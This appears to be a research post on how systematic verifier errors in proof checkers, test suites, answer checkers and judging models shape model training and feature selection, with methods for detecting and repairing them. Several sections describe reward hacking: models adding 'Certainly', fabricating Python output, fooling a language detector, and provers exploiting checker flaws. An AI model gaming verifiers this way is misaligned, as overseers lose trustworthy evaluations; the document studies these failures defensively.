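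Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned whole models on six sets of labels with identical error rates. One set came from a weak model. For the other five, they started with correct labels and flipped those of:

1. randomly chosen examples;
2. the longest examples;
3. the shortest examples;
4. the examples on which a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident;
5. the examples on which that strong model was most confidently correct.

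The results varied widely between these sets, in ways that the error rate alone would not have predicted. The student often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random flips, but when they came from a weak model, it often improved for a while and then began to reproduce them. It learned the errors on the longest examples much faster.

A choice among linear candidates might be less vulnerable to the length errors than fine-tuning was. To match a verifier that is wrong about every long example, a feature must accept an item if it is true or long, but not both. A weighted sum of a truth score and a length score cannot do this with a single threshold, so a linear candidate could match such a verifier only if the activations already contained that combination. A verifier that wrongly accepts long examples but never wrongly rejects them is more dangerous because a weighted sum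 can match it, as with the old misconceptions.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues put the weak model's label in the prompt, where the student could simply read it, and the student nearly always learned to copy it. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the student is no better than the weak model and 1 if it is as good as a model trained on correct labels. Ordinary fine-tuning normally recovered about 0.2 of the gap on these tasks, but only 0.002 with the label in the prompt. An extra training term that rewards confident answers normally raised the figure to about 0.8, but here it reached only 0.046 on average, with large differences between tasks.

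In the main experiments, which did not use these artificial labels, the largest students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues were not reassured by this, because their students may have had no ready-made features for imitating a small model, whereas future models will probably have good representations of human behaviour, including human mistakes.

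Students don't always inherit persistent, systematic errors in their teachers' labels. In a later paper, *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed a simple kind of model whose error they could calculate. They found that a student's error could fall faster than its teacher's as the amount of data grew, whether the teacher's error came mainly from what it could not fit or from chance features of its training sample. In some cases the student's error fell at the best possible rate even though the teacher's error did not fall at all.

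*Trust Functions* (2026) treats training on weak labels as a problem of learning which labels to trust. It cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can destabilise training when the test questions differ from the training questions. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) is about choosing a weak supervisor by what the student inherits from it.

### Random errors in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. Rad and colleagues worked out how random errors affect this. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer, σ the standard deviation of the reward and c a positive constant that depends on the learning rate. For a widely used training algorithm, they derive

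dp/dt = −c J p²(1 − p)² / σ,

where J is again one minus the two error rates. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and a smaller J mainly makes this slower. If J is negative, they take over. Nothing changes if the model never gives a right answer, because p is then 1 and training has nothing to reinforce. When Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, accuracy rose for positive J and fell for negative J, as the equation predicts.

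Flipping 40% of the verdicts leaves J at 0.2, so training should still work. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* that it worked with little loss of performance. Egashira and colleagues note that Cai and colleagues found a larger loss but recovered it with a correction that amounts to changing the learning rate.

### Systematic errors in reinforcement learning

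Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on the same task, adding and subtracting decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps each, then tested them on new problems with a perfect verifier. Before training, Qwen got 20.6% right and OLMo 16.2%.

| Verifier's error during training | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
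| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by less than four percentage points and OLMo's by up to 13.5. Even if noise only slows training, the delay can matter a good deal when the number of steps is fixed.

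The systematic false negatives did little damage, because the models could learn to avoid them. Egashira and colleagues tried a verifier that rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector. After a delay, both models improved at arithmetic.

Systematic false positives were much worse, and the harm depended on what the model had to do to trigger them. To trigger the "Certainly" error, the model put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning. Once nearly every answer earned a reward, training did little to improve the model further. To trigger the "python" error, it wrote code it could not run and made up the output, so training rewarded a way of answering that was nearly always wrong.

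To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger as the average score of the answers that contain it. To score each answer, they subtract the average correctness of all answers to the same question from its true correctness (1 or 0), then divide by the standard deviation of correctness across those answers. If two of four answers are right, the right ones score +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears in both right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

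They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. The table shows four of the phrases and the average true correctness the model settled at for each.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of answers containing it at the start | Final correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
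| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers, and accuracy then levelled off. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage could either disappear or spread, depending on how common they were. "Let me verify" was rare enough that training on correct answers removed it before it could spread. "Reason step by" was common enough to take over, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

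A verifier with fewer errors at the start could also do more harm. Egashira and colleagues restricted the verifier that accepts near misses on both sides of the right answer to one side. It made fewer mistakes, but the trained models were less accurate, probably because the rewards consistently pushed their answers too high or too low. In another test, the verifier accepted answers containing "python" only half the time, and neither model learned to exploit the error.

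### Wrong answers that the model already favours

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that random flips are a poor model of real training, where the checker is usually a fixed rule and the mistakes are in the answer key. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had tested an answer key with mistakes in *Spurious Rewards*, using a model's own wrong answers as the key, and reported accuracy within 5% of training on a correct key. Zhu and Kang rechecked that key and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. They removed these and kept 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

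Training on the cleaned set of wrong answers gave 8 to 10% lower accuracy than training on correct ones, which was no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. The model's average reward was also 149% higher than with the correct key, because it already tended to give these wrong answers. An answer key of random integers was even worse and left the model less accurate than before training. Such a key rejects almost every answer, right or wrong, so J is close to zero. Rad and colleagues' equation predicts no change when J is zero, so the fall in accuracy must come from something the equation leaves out.

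Zhu and Kang also tried the correction from Cai and colleagues on a dataset in which half of the answers were wrong. They gave it the true error rates, which nobody would know in practice, but it did not consistently improve on uncorrected training. Neither did four other algorithms. The correction assumes that an error is equally likely on every question, but in this dataset the likelihood depended on the question.

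Human mistakes had a comparable effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset of questions paired with database queries and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones, and the noise correction again did not reliably help.

### From training to choosing

A model in training can discover a verifier's error, but a choice among finished features goes wrong only if a matching candidate is already on the list. Suppose a verifier accepts right answers and any answer containing "python", and it labels these 1,000 answers:

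| Answers | Number | Verifier | Truth feature | "Contains 'python'" | "Right, or contains 'python'" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 200 | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Wrong, with "python" | 10 | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Wrong, without "python" | 790 | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Agreement with the verifier | | | 990 | 800 | 1,000 |

The feature that detects only the word would not be chosen over the truth feature, even though the same error ruined both models in training. The mixed feature would be chosen over the truth feature, but only if the search found it.

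The mild effect of systematic false negatives in training does not carry over to choosing a feature. A model in training can learn to avoid the formula marker that makes a verifier reject right answers, but the items in a labelled pool are fixed. A feature for "right, and without the marker" therefore matches the verifier better than the truth feature does. An item that the verifier and the rival feature both get wrong counts the same in the expected gap r − s whether they wrongly accept it or wrongly reject it.

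Zhu and Kang's result suggests a problem with using a judging model as the verifier. If the judge is closely related to the model under study, the two may share misconceptions. The judge's labels would then favour a feature that tracks the model's beliefs over one that tracks truth more accurately.

Quirky models would allow a direct test of the choice between features. A model could be trained so that, when the prompt mentions Bob, it gives the verdicts of a verifier that accepts every correct sum and also every sum whose first digit is one too high. Suppose that, of 1,000 sums, 500 are correct, 100 have a first digit that is one too high and 400 are wrong in other ways. This verifier is 90% accurate, the same average accuracy as a verifier that flips 10% of correct labels at random. Using labels for three of the 100 sums on which Bob's feature and the truth feature disagree, the random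 verifier should lead to the truth feature being chosen 97% of the time, and the systematic verifier should never do so. Those two results follow from arithmetic, but the experiment would also show whether a search without labels includes Bob's feature among the candidates, and how often it would include the matching feature for a verifier whose verdicts the model had never seen in training.

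## What errors proof checkers, test suites and judges make

Researchers planted most of the systematic errors in those experiments. The verifiers people use in practice make their own errors, and how easily a feature could match those errors depends on the kind of verifier.

### Proof checkers and misstated theorems

A proof checker reads a statement and a proof, both written in a formal language, and accepts the proof if every step follows from fixed rules. In Lean, a formal language that many mathematicians use, a small program called the kernel does this check. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel's guarantee covers only the formal statement. If someone mistranslated the original problem, the kernel can correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

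One example is a competition problem about an infinite word made of the letters a and b, which repeats with smallest period N. The Lean version required that no number below N be a period. But zero is below N, and shifting a word by zero places never changes it, so no word meets the requirement. Because anything follows from a contradictory assumption, the theorem could be proved without any combinatorics. Lean's arithmetic conventions cause other mistakes. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0.

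Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five benchmarks for theorem proving, in 13 released versions with about 10,000 problems. The checks produced 4,833 findings, many of them warnings that a formula might run into one of these conventions. Mechanical proofs, such as counterexamples, confirmed 398 of the findings. Neither number is an error rate, because one problem can appear in several versions and trigger several warnings. Half of the 398 concern axioms in a single benchmark, and a solver can "prove" an axiom just by citing it. FormalMath, a set of 5,560 problems, had 141 confirmed findings, or about one for every 39 problems. Automatic checks also miss most statements that are provable but don't mean what was intended.

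Mistranslation causes errors in both directions. If the formal statement is too weak, the checker accepts a proof that doesn't settle the original question. An AI system resolved Problem 124 on the mathematician Paul Erdős's list this way, and nobody had noticed that the formal version was weaker than the one he intended. If the formal statement is accidentally false, no valid proof exists, so the checker never accepts the original claim, even if it is true. *Checking the Checkers* reports on a system that automatically translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 84.5%. Mistranslation is the most likely explanation for most of the wrong answers it accepts.

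Failure to find a proof is a poor reason to label a statement false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and gave them to two small theorem-proving models. One model proved three of them and the other proved two. Labelling the unproved statements false would presumably have been wrong nearly every time. To label a statement false reliably, one needs a proof of its negation.

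Suppose each item is an informal claim with a formal translation, and the checker has a proof of either the translation or its negation. The main rival to the truth feature is then "the formal statement is true", which matches the checker's verdict on every item and differs from the truth feature only on mistranslated ones. A model that reads both versions may well represent the truth of each. If the question was about the formal statement, the checker has made no error.

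### Flaws in the checker itself

A kernel can also be wrong about the formal statement. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open claim about sequences of whole numbers. The kernel accepted it because of a flaw in how it handled certain nested definitions. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug was reported on 28 July and fixed one hour later.

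Nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted the disproof, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*. Nanoda did not share the kernel's flaw but had an unrelated one, and Kumar's proof exploited both (Lean release notes, 2026). Separate programs therefore protect well against accidental errors, but less well against a proof designed to get past all of them.

This was the second kernel flaw fixed that month. Patrick Hulin had found the first with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). In August, the notes for a larger release listed five flaws that could let the kernel accept a false theorem, including the two from July (Lean, 2026). Two of the five could also mislead users of comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

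Other errors arise in the software around the kernel. Before version 4.20.0, Lean could report success for a proof that the kernel had never checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three such proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in a text-handling function that made Lean display a nonsensical proof as checked.

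These cases don't give an error rate either, because people found several of them by looking for weaknesses. For short proofs of ordinary arithmetic statements, the rate is probably close to zero. A candidate feature also seems unlikely to match such errors, because the wrongly accepted items share an odd construction in the proof, and a feature computed from the statement alone can't depend on that construction. The risk is greater when a model trained against the checker writes the proofs, since training can reinforce the use of a flaw in the checker.

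### The Riemann hypothesis as a labelled item

A proof checker can label a question that no person has been able to answer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, describes how prime numbers are distributed. The proof has about 17 million lines. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Fields medalist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it.

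Mathematicians checked for both a misstated theorem and a faulty kernel. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have weakened it to make this proof work. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, as a further check that the formal statement has the right meaning.

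To guard against kernel flaws, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran several checkers written in different languages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checkers ran on an inert export of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Nanoda accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche in a little over three. One team later compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines and confirmed that version too, according to Datta's *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026).

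The label is correct, but it does little to distinguish the truth feature from the most worrying alternative, a feature for "experts believe this". Most mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true, so both features match the label. The label is, however, evidence against a feature for "people have proved this" in a model trained before November 2026.

### Test suites

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It accepts a wrong program if none of those inputs exposes the fault, so its errors are mostly false acceptances. Zhang (2026) measured this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* using MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. An extended version adds about 105 tests per task. Of a small model's programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the added ones.

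The extra tests are sometimes wrong too. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones during a series of training runs, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Treating the larger suite as the truth would therefore have roughly doubled the error count. In most of the other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task didn't allow, expected a different convention or ran out of time. The first version of the audit put the share of wrong programs at 68.8%, which fell as the audit rules covered more of these cases. With two other small models, the shares were 45.4% and 62.8%.

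The false positive rate α is the share of wrong programs that the verifier accepts. It is easy to confuse with the share of accepted programs that are wrong. In the table, this second share is fixed at 15.3%, and the verifier is assumed never to reject a right program.

| Programs accepted, out of 1,000 | Wrong programs accepted | All wrong programs | False positive rate α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 77 | 577 | 13% |
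| 800 | 122 | 322 | 38% |
| 900 | 138 | 238 | 58% |

Once α exceeds one half, another feature can be chosen over the truth feature even if the errors are random. A test suite can have an α above one half even when 85% of the programs it accepts are correct, if most of the programs it tests come from a good programmer.

MBPP's errors are concentrated in certain tasks, so they are far from random. Before training, Zhang found at least one suspect program on 77 of 250 tasks. On those tasks, 45.9% of the programs accepted during training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

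The models also tended to make the same errors before training. Zhang examined 11 recurring errors and found that, for nine of them, the wrong programs that passed the tests before training gave the same wrong output at least as often as those that passed during training. If a model gives this output because it believes the output is right, a feature that tracks the model's belief will make the same error as the test suite. A feature for "works on ordinary inputs" could also match many of the errors without representing the particular tests, as long as most of the tests use ordinary inputs.

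Suites for larger programs have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems that a model must fix by writing a patch. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit in which an automated attacker searched for patches that were known to be incorrect but still passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and for 18.4% with a single attempt. These are shares of tasks with a gap that a deliberate search can find, so the share of wrong patches among ordinary accepted ones could be much lower. Adding tests can cause the opposite error, where correct patches are rejected. When language models wrote tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

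### Answer checkers

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with an answer key by fixed rules. Most of its errors are rejections of right answers. Cai and colleagues give the example of 12/36 being rejected when the key has 1/3. According to *Checking the Checkers*, rule-based checkers have a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics, but their average recall, the share of right answers they accept, is 0.86 to 0.93. Their false negative rate β is therefore 7 to 14%. On general science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58, so β rises to between 42 and 65%.

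Most of these rejections result from how the answer is written. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were right, and these were usually rejected for differences in language, formatting or notation. In another audit, four configurations of widely used checkers were given the same answers, rewritten but still mathematically identical to the key, and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of these answers. A checker's published error rate may therefore be a poor guide to how the same software performs with other settings.

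A checker that rejects right answers in unusual notation can favor a feature for "right, and written in the usual way" over the truth feature. Suppose a checker labels 1,000 answers, half of them right, and 50 of the right ones use unusual notation. The checker rejects 40 of those 50 and makes no other mistakes, so its precision is perfect and its recall is 0.92. The truth feature matches the checker's labels on 960 answers, while the rival feature, which rejects all 50, matches them on 990. A model probably represents notation, since it is visible in the text, and a weighted sum of a truth score and a notation score could produce this rival.

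Labels on several answers to one question also provide less evidence than the same number of independent labels. One study found a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same question. By the usual formula for equally correlated observations, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), eight such labels provide about as much information about the checker's error rate as 1.7 independent ones. The question's difficulty may cause some of this correlation.

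Answer checkers occasionally accept wrong answers, and these errors can be systematic too. One audited checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. It is a real example of the "approximately right" verifier, but its tolerance is much smaller than 1%. A feature with a wide tolerance would accept many near misses that this checker rejects, so the truth feature would be chosen over it.

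### Judging models

A judging model is a language model that reads an answer, often together with the correct one, and decides whether to accept it. Judges recognise unusual notation better than fixed rules do, but they tend to accept too much. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, *Checking the Checkers* gives these rates for a rule-based checker and a judge:

| Verifier | False positive rate α | False negative rate β | J = 1 − α − β |
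|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Judging model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

Some judges are strict rather than lenient. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers in one test set but rejected 39.2% of the right ones.

Judges' false positives often depend on wording. Some judges accept responses that contain only a symbol or a stock opening phrase. The average false positive rate on such responses was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. These models are no longer new, but larger judges did not reliably have lower rates in the same test. In another study, researchers trained a model on scores from a judge that graded reasoning step by step, then rephrased the model's responses. The rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in score.

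A language model is quite likely to contain a feature for "reads like a correct solution", which would share these errors. The judge bases its verdict on the same text that the studied model reads, and both models probably learned from similar data. The studied model therefore seems more likely to have a feature that tracks whether a judge accepts a solution than one that tracks whether another automatic verifier does, though nobody appears to have tested this directly.

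Replacing one judge with another may not change the errors much. One study found that nine leading judges provided only about two independent votes. This corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44 under the formula for correlated observations.

Judges may also be poor at recognising their own errors. Zhang asked two leading models to judge wrong programs that had passed the MBPP tests. Both did badly on programs they had written. Even the best judge scored far lower on these programs than on a weaker model's. Two models on one set of tasks are not much evidence, but the result fits earlier work cited by Zhang, which found that stronger models' errors were harder to detect in mathematics, factual knowledge and language reasoning.

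### Answers from stronger models

A verifier's error rate can rise even when the verifier stays the same. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study of judges that work without an answer key. As the models writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected (the true negative rate) fell from 0.68 to 0.17, so the false positive rate α rose from 0.32 to 0.83. One likely reason is that stronger models no longer make obvious mistakes, so their wrong answers are more convincing.

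This can reverse the choice of feature. Suppose a rival wrongly accepts 100 wrong answers and otherwise matches the truth feature. If the judge's errors are random, the truth feature's expected lead is 100(1 − 2α) items, which is 36 for the weak model's answers and −66 for the strong model's. The corrected score S still ranks the truth feature first if J is positive, which for the strong model's answers requires the judge to accept more than 83% of right answers.

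In the same study, the judge rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A feature for "right, and not too hard" would therefore match the judge's labels almost as well as the truth feature. On right answers to the hardest problems, the truth feature would match 51% of the labels and this rival 49%. Even if the errors within that group are random, it would take about 6,800 labels from the group to give the truth feature a 95% chance of matching more of them than the rival. If the rejection rate were two percentage points higher, the rival would be expected to match more labels than the truth feature.

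Error rates don't always rise during training. In Zhang's training runs, the share of accepted programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the margin of error. Those runs used fixed tests, models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and only 400 training steps, so the models had little opportunity to become much stronger. A judge's error rate on one model's answers may be far lower than its error rate on a stronger model's answers to the same questions.

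## Finding and handling errors that favour a candidate

A few checks can often show whether a verifier's errors favour a candidate, which its average error rate doesn't show. Suppose a search has returned two candidates, f and g, and an answer checker has labelled 1,000 proposed answers to sums. Every sum has a whole-number answer, and nobody has documented the checker's settings.

| The candidates' verdicts | Answers | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
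|---|---|---|---|
| Both say right | 480 | 461 | 19 |
| Both say wrong | 480 | 0 | 480 |
| f says wrong, g says right | 40 | 26 | 14 |

The checker agrees with g on 967 answers and with f on 955, so the simplest rule picks g.

### Compare the conflict rates

Where the candidates agree, the checker contradicts them on 19 of 960 answers, or 2%. On the 40 disputed answers, it contradicts g 35% of the time and f 65% of the time.

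If g makes no mistakes, all 40 disputed answers are right, and the checker rejected 14 of them (35%). It rejected only 4% of the answers that both candidates label right. At a random rejection rate of 4%, the chance of 14 or more rejections out of 40 is less than one in a billion. If f makes no mistakes, the disputed answers are all wrong, and the checker accepted 65% of them but none of the 480 that both candidates label wrong. Neither case fits a checker that errs at random at the same rates everywhere. A nearly even split on the disputed answers is therefore a warning sign when the checker rarely disagrees with the candidates elsewhere.

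A split of 26 disputed answers for g and 14 for f doesn't prove that the checker's errors favour g, because there are harmless explanations. Perhaps neither candidate is exact, and f is right about the 14 answers while g is right about the 26. In that case the checker made no mistakes on the disputed answers, and g is the better candidate. Or perhaps g is exact, and the disputed answers are in a notation that the checker often fails to read. More labels from the same checker can't distinguish these cases, as the identification argument shows.

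We can look for a pattern in the disputed answers by sorting them by visible properties, such as length, notation or size. Suppose the checker accepted all 26 disputed answers of 10,000 or more and rejected all 14 smaller ones. A different candidate then wins in each group. If one candidate were exact and the errors were random and uncommon, the same candidate should win in both. A reversal indicates that either the checker or the candidates behave differently in the two groups, but it doesn't show which. A weaker pattern could also be chance, since sorting 40 answers by 50 properties will probably turn up a few that seem to matter.

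A one-sided split can occur even when the winning candidate tracks the checker's verdicts rather than the truth. If g copied the checker exactly, it would win all 40 disputed answers. The 2% conflict rate may also underestimate the checker's error rate, because a mistake the checker shares with both candidates causes no conflict.

### Audit the disputed answers

An *audit* checks selected labels by a method that takes more work but is more reliable, such as working out the sum exactly. In the analysis by Moya and colleagues, auditing one accepted answer rules out every account of correctness that gives that answer the opposite label. Many accounts remain, since the other answers could still be right or wrong in any combination. An audit is much more informative when there is a list of candidates. If either f or g is exact, a single error-free audit of any disputed answer shows which one it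 is, and so settles all 40 disputed answers.

For example, one disputed item might be 23,418 + 31,207 = 54,626. The correct sum is 54,625, so g is wrong on this item and cannot be exact.

If neither candidate is exact, one audit isn't enough. Suppose the better candidate is right on a share p of the disputed answers, and the audit errs at random with probability a. An audit label then matches the better candidate with probability

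p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a.

The table gives the smallest odd number of randomly drawn audits for which the majority picks the worse candidate at most 5% of the time.

| Audit's error rate a | p = 100% | p = 90% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 5% | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 10% | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| 20% | 7 | 11 | 19 |

These audits must come from the disputed answers, which make up only 4% of the pool.

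The reversal at 10,000 is a reason to audit both groups. Suppose we audit five randomly chosen disputed answers from each group, and all ten turn out to be off by one, which makes f right on all ten. If g were right on half of the 26 larger answers, the chance of it being wrong on all five audited from that group would be about 2%. This leaves little support for the idea that each candidate is right in one group.

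Experiments on training also support choosing carefully which samples to label. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models mostly on labels the models had generated themselves, and obtained true labels for a small number of selected samples. According to *Checking the Checkers*, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented training from collapsing when the method chose the problems, but not when they were chosen at random.

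The table assumes that the audit's errors are random. An auditor who recomputes the sums with software that has the same tolerance as the checker will repeat the checker's mistakes, and a person who has already seen the checker's verdict may repeat them too. A check that takes more work can also be wrong, as the extended test suite in Zhang's study sometimes was.

Audits of easy items may also be a poor guide to errors on hard ones. People can audit only what they can work out, and a verifier may behave very differently on harder items, like the judge that rejected far more right answers to hard problems than to easy ones. Candidates can also behave differently on harder items, since the human simulator matches the truth feature only where people judge correctly.

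It therefore helps to record how hard each audited item was. If f wins nearly all the easy audits but only 60% of the hardest ones, its lead may disappear on even harder questions. A steady lead is more encouraging, but assuming it will continue on harder questions is still an extrapolation.

### Plant items with known answers

Some items need no audit because we know the truth from how we made them. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested answer checkers this way. Xin rewrote correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so any rejection was a false negative. Other changes, such as adding 1, made the answers wrong, so any acceptance was a false positive. Xin used 43 kinds of change and 4,990 starting answers to collect 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations, without asking anyone to judge an answer.

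The off-by-one answers revealed an error much like the one in the example. Three of the configurations rejected all of these answers. The fourth allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. Overall, it accepted 16.0% of them.

Planted items can test the candidates as well as the checker. In the example, we could write 60 new sums with known answers, half of them at or above 10,000, and add one to each answer. If f rejects all 60, g accepts all 60 and the checker accepts the 30 larger ones, that would explain both the reversal and g's higher score. To test the rival explanation, that the checker rejects right answers below 10,000, we could also plant right answers in the same notation as the 14 it rejected. If it accepts these, notation is probably not why it rejected the 14.

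Sixty is a reasonable number of such wrong answers to test. If a candidate accepted 5% of them, the chance that it would reject 59 in a row would be just under 5%. Testing a checker with a fixed rule takes far fewer, provided they fall on both sides of its threshold.

The same approach works with other verifiers. One can change a comparison sign in a correct program, or add a stock opening phrase to a wrong solution before showing it to a judging model. Planted items can even be hard to check. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but recovering them from the product can take a very long time, so whoever wrote the question knows an answer that few others could work out.

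The main weakness is that people plant only the properties they think of. Xin found that stray spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the wrongful rejections by one configuration, although an earlier report had blamed difficulty parsing mathematical notation. Artificial items may also be unusual inputs for the language model, so a feature that fails on them might still work on ordinary text.

Xin also separated rejections from cases where the checker crashed or timed out. One configuration gave no verdict on 12.7% of the harmless rewrites but was correct on all the others. Counting those failures as rejections would favour a feature for "right, and in a form the checker can read" over the truth feature. It is better to treat them as missing labels.

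### Add a verifier with different weaknesses

A second verifier helps most when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose each verifier errs on 20% of items. The table shows how reliable their agreement is for different correlations between their errors, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means they always err together.

| Correlation between errors | Both right | Both wrong | Odds that a shared verdict is right |
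|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 4.0% | 16 to 1 |
| 0.39 | 70.2% | 10.2% | 7 to 1 |
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 4 to 1 |

If the two verifiers' errors are independent, the second verifier raises the odds from 4:1 to 16:1. If the second only repeats the first, the odds stay at 4:1, and anyone who assumes independence will overestimate them by a factor of four.

The middle row uses the average correlation that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured between nine judging models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. By the formula for correlated observations, nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 provide 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

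The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. The predicted figure for a majority of independent judges with the same individual error patterns was about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

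Using judges from different companies barely helped. The average correlation was 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different ones, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, and the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. In other work, a method that explicitly models what the judges have in common did better than majority voting on most benchmarks, according to *Checking the Checkers*. The panel used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may be either more alike or less alike.

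Even 2.18 effective votes may be too high an estimate for choosing a feature, because it is an average over all items and the choice depends on the disputed ones. If all nine judges accept solutions that read well, and g is a feature for reading well, their errors on the disputed items may be almost perfectly correlated. Using nine judges instead of one would then increase confidence in the wrong feature.

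A second verifier is more useful if it works differently from the first. In the example, a checker with the same tolerance would accept the same 26 answers, and g would win by 52 labels to 28. A program that compares the digits exactly would reject all 40 disputed answers. Suppose it also rejects 5% of the answers that both candidates label as right, because of their notation. If g were always right, this program would have rejected all 40 disputed answers wrongly, despite rejecting only 5% elsewhere. The other explanation, that the first checker is too lenient with large numbers, requires only one simple fault.

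The 26 answers on which the two checkers differ are also good ones to audit first. A second source can be useful even if it isn't accurate overall. *Checking the Checkers* describes an answer-checking tool that was right only 25 to 39% of the time when it accepted an answer. Using its verdicts to weight a model's votes improved training on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, while using them to discard answers made training worse.

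### Repair the verifier

Once we know the fault, fixing it is usually better than working around it. If we set the checker's tolerance to zero for whole numbers, it rejects all 40 disputed answers. It then agrees with f on 981 answers and with g on 941. The corrected labels are also better for later uses.

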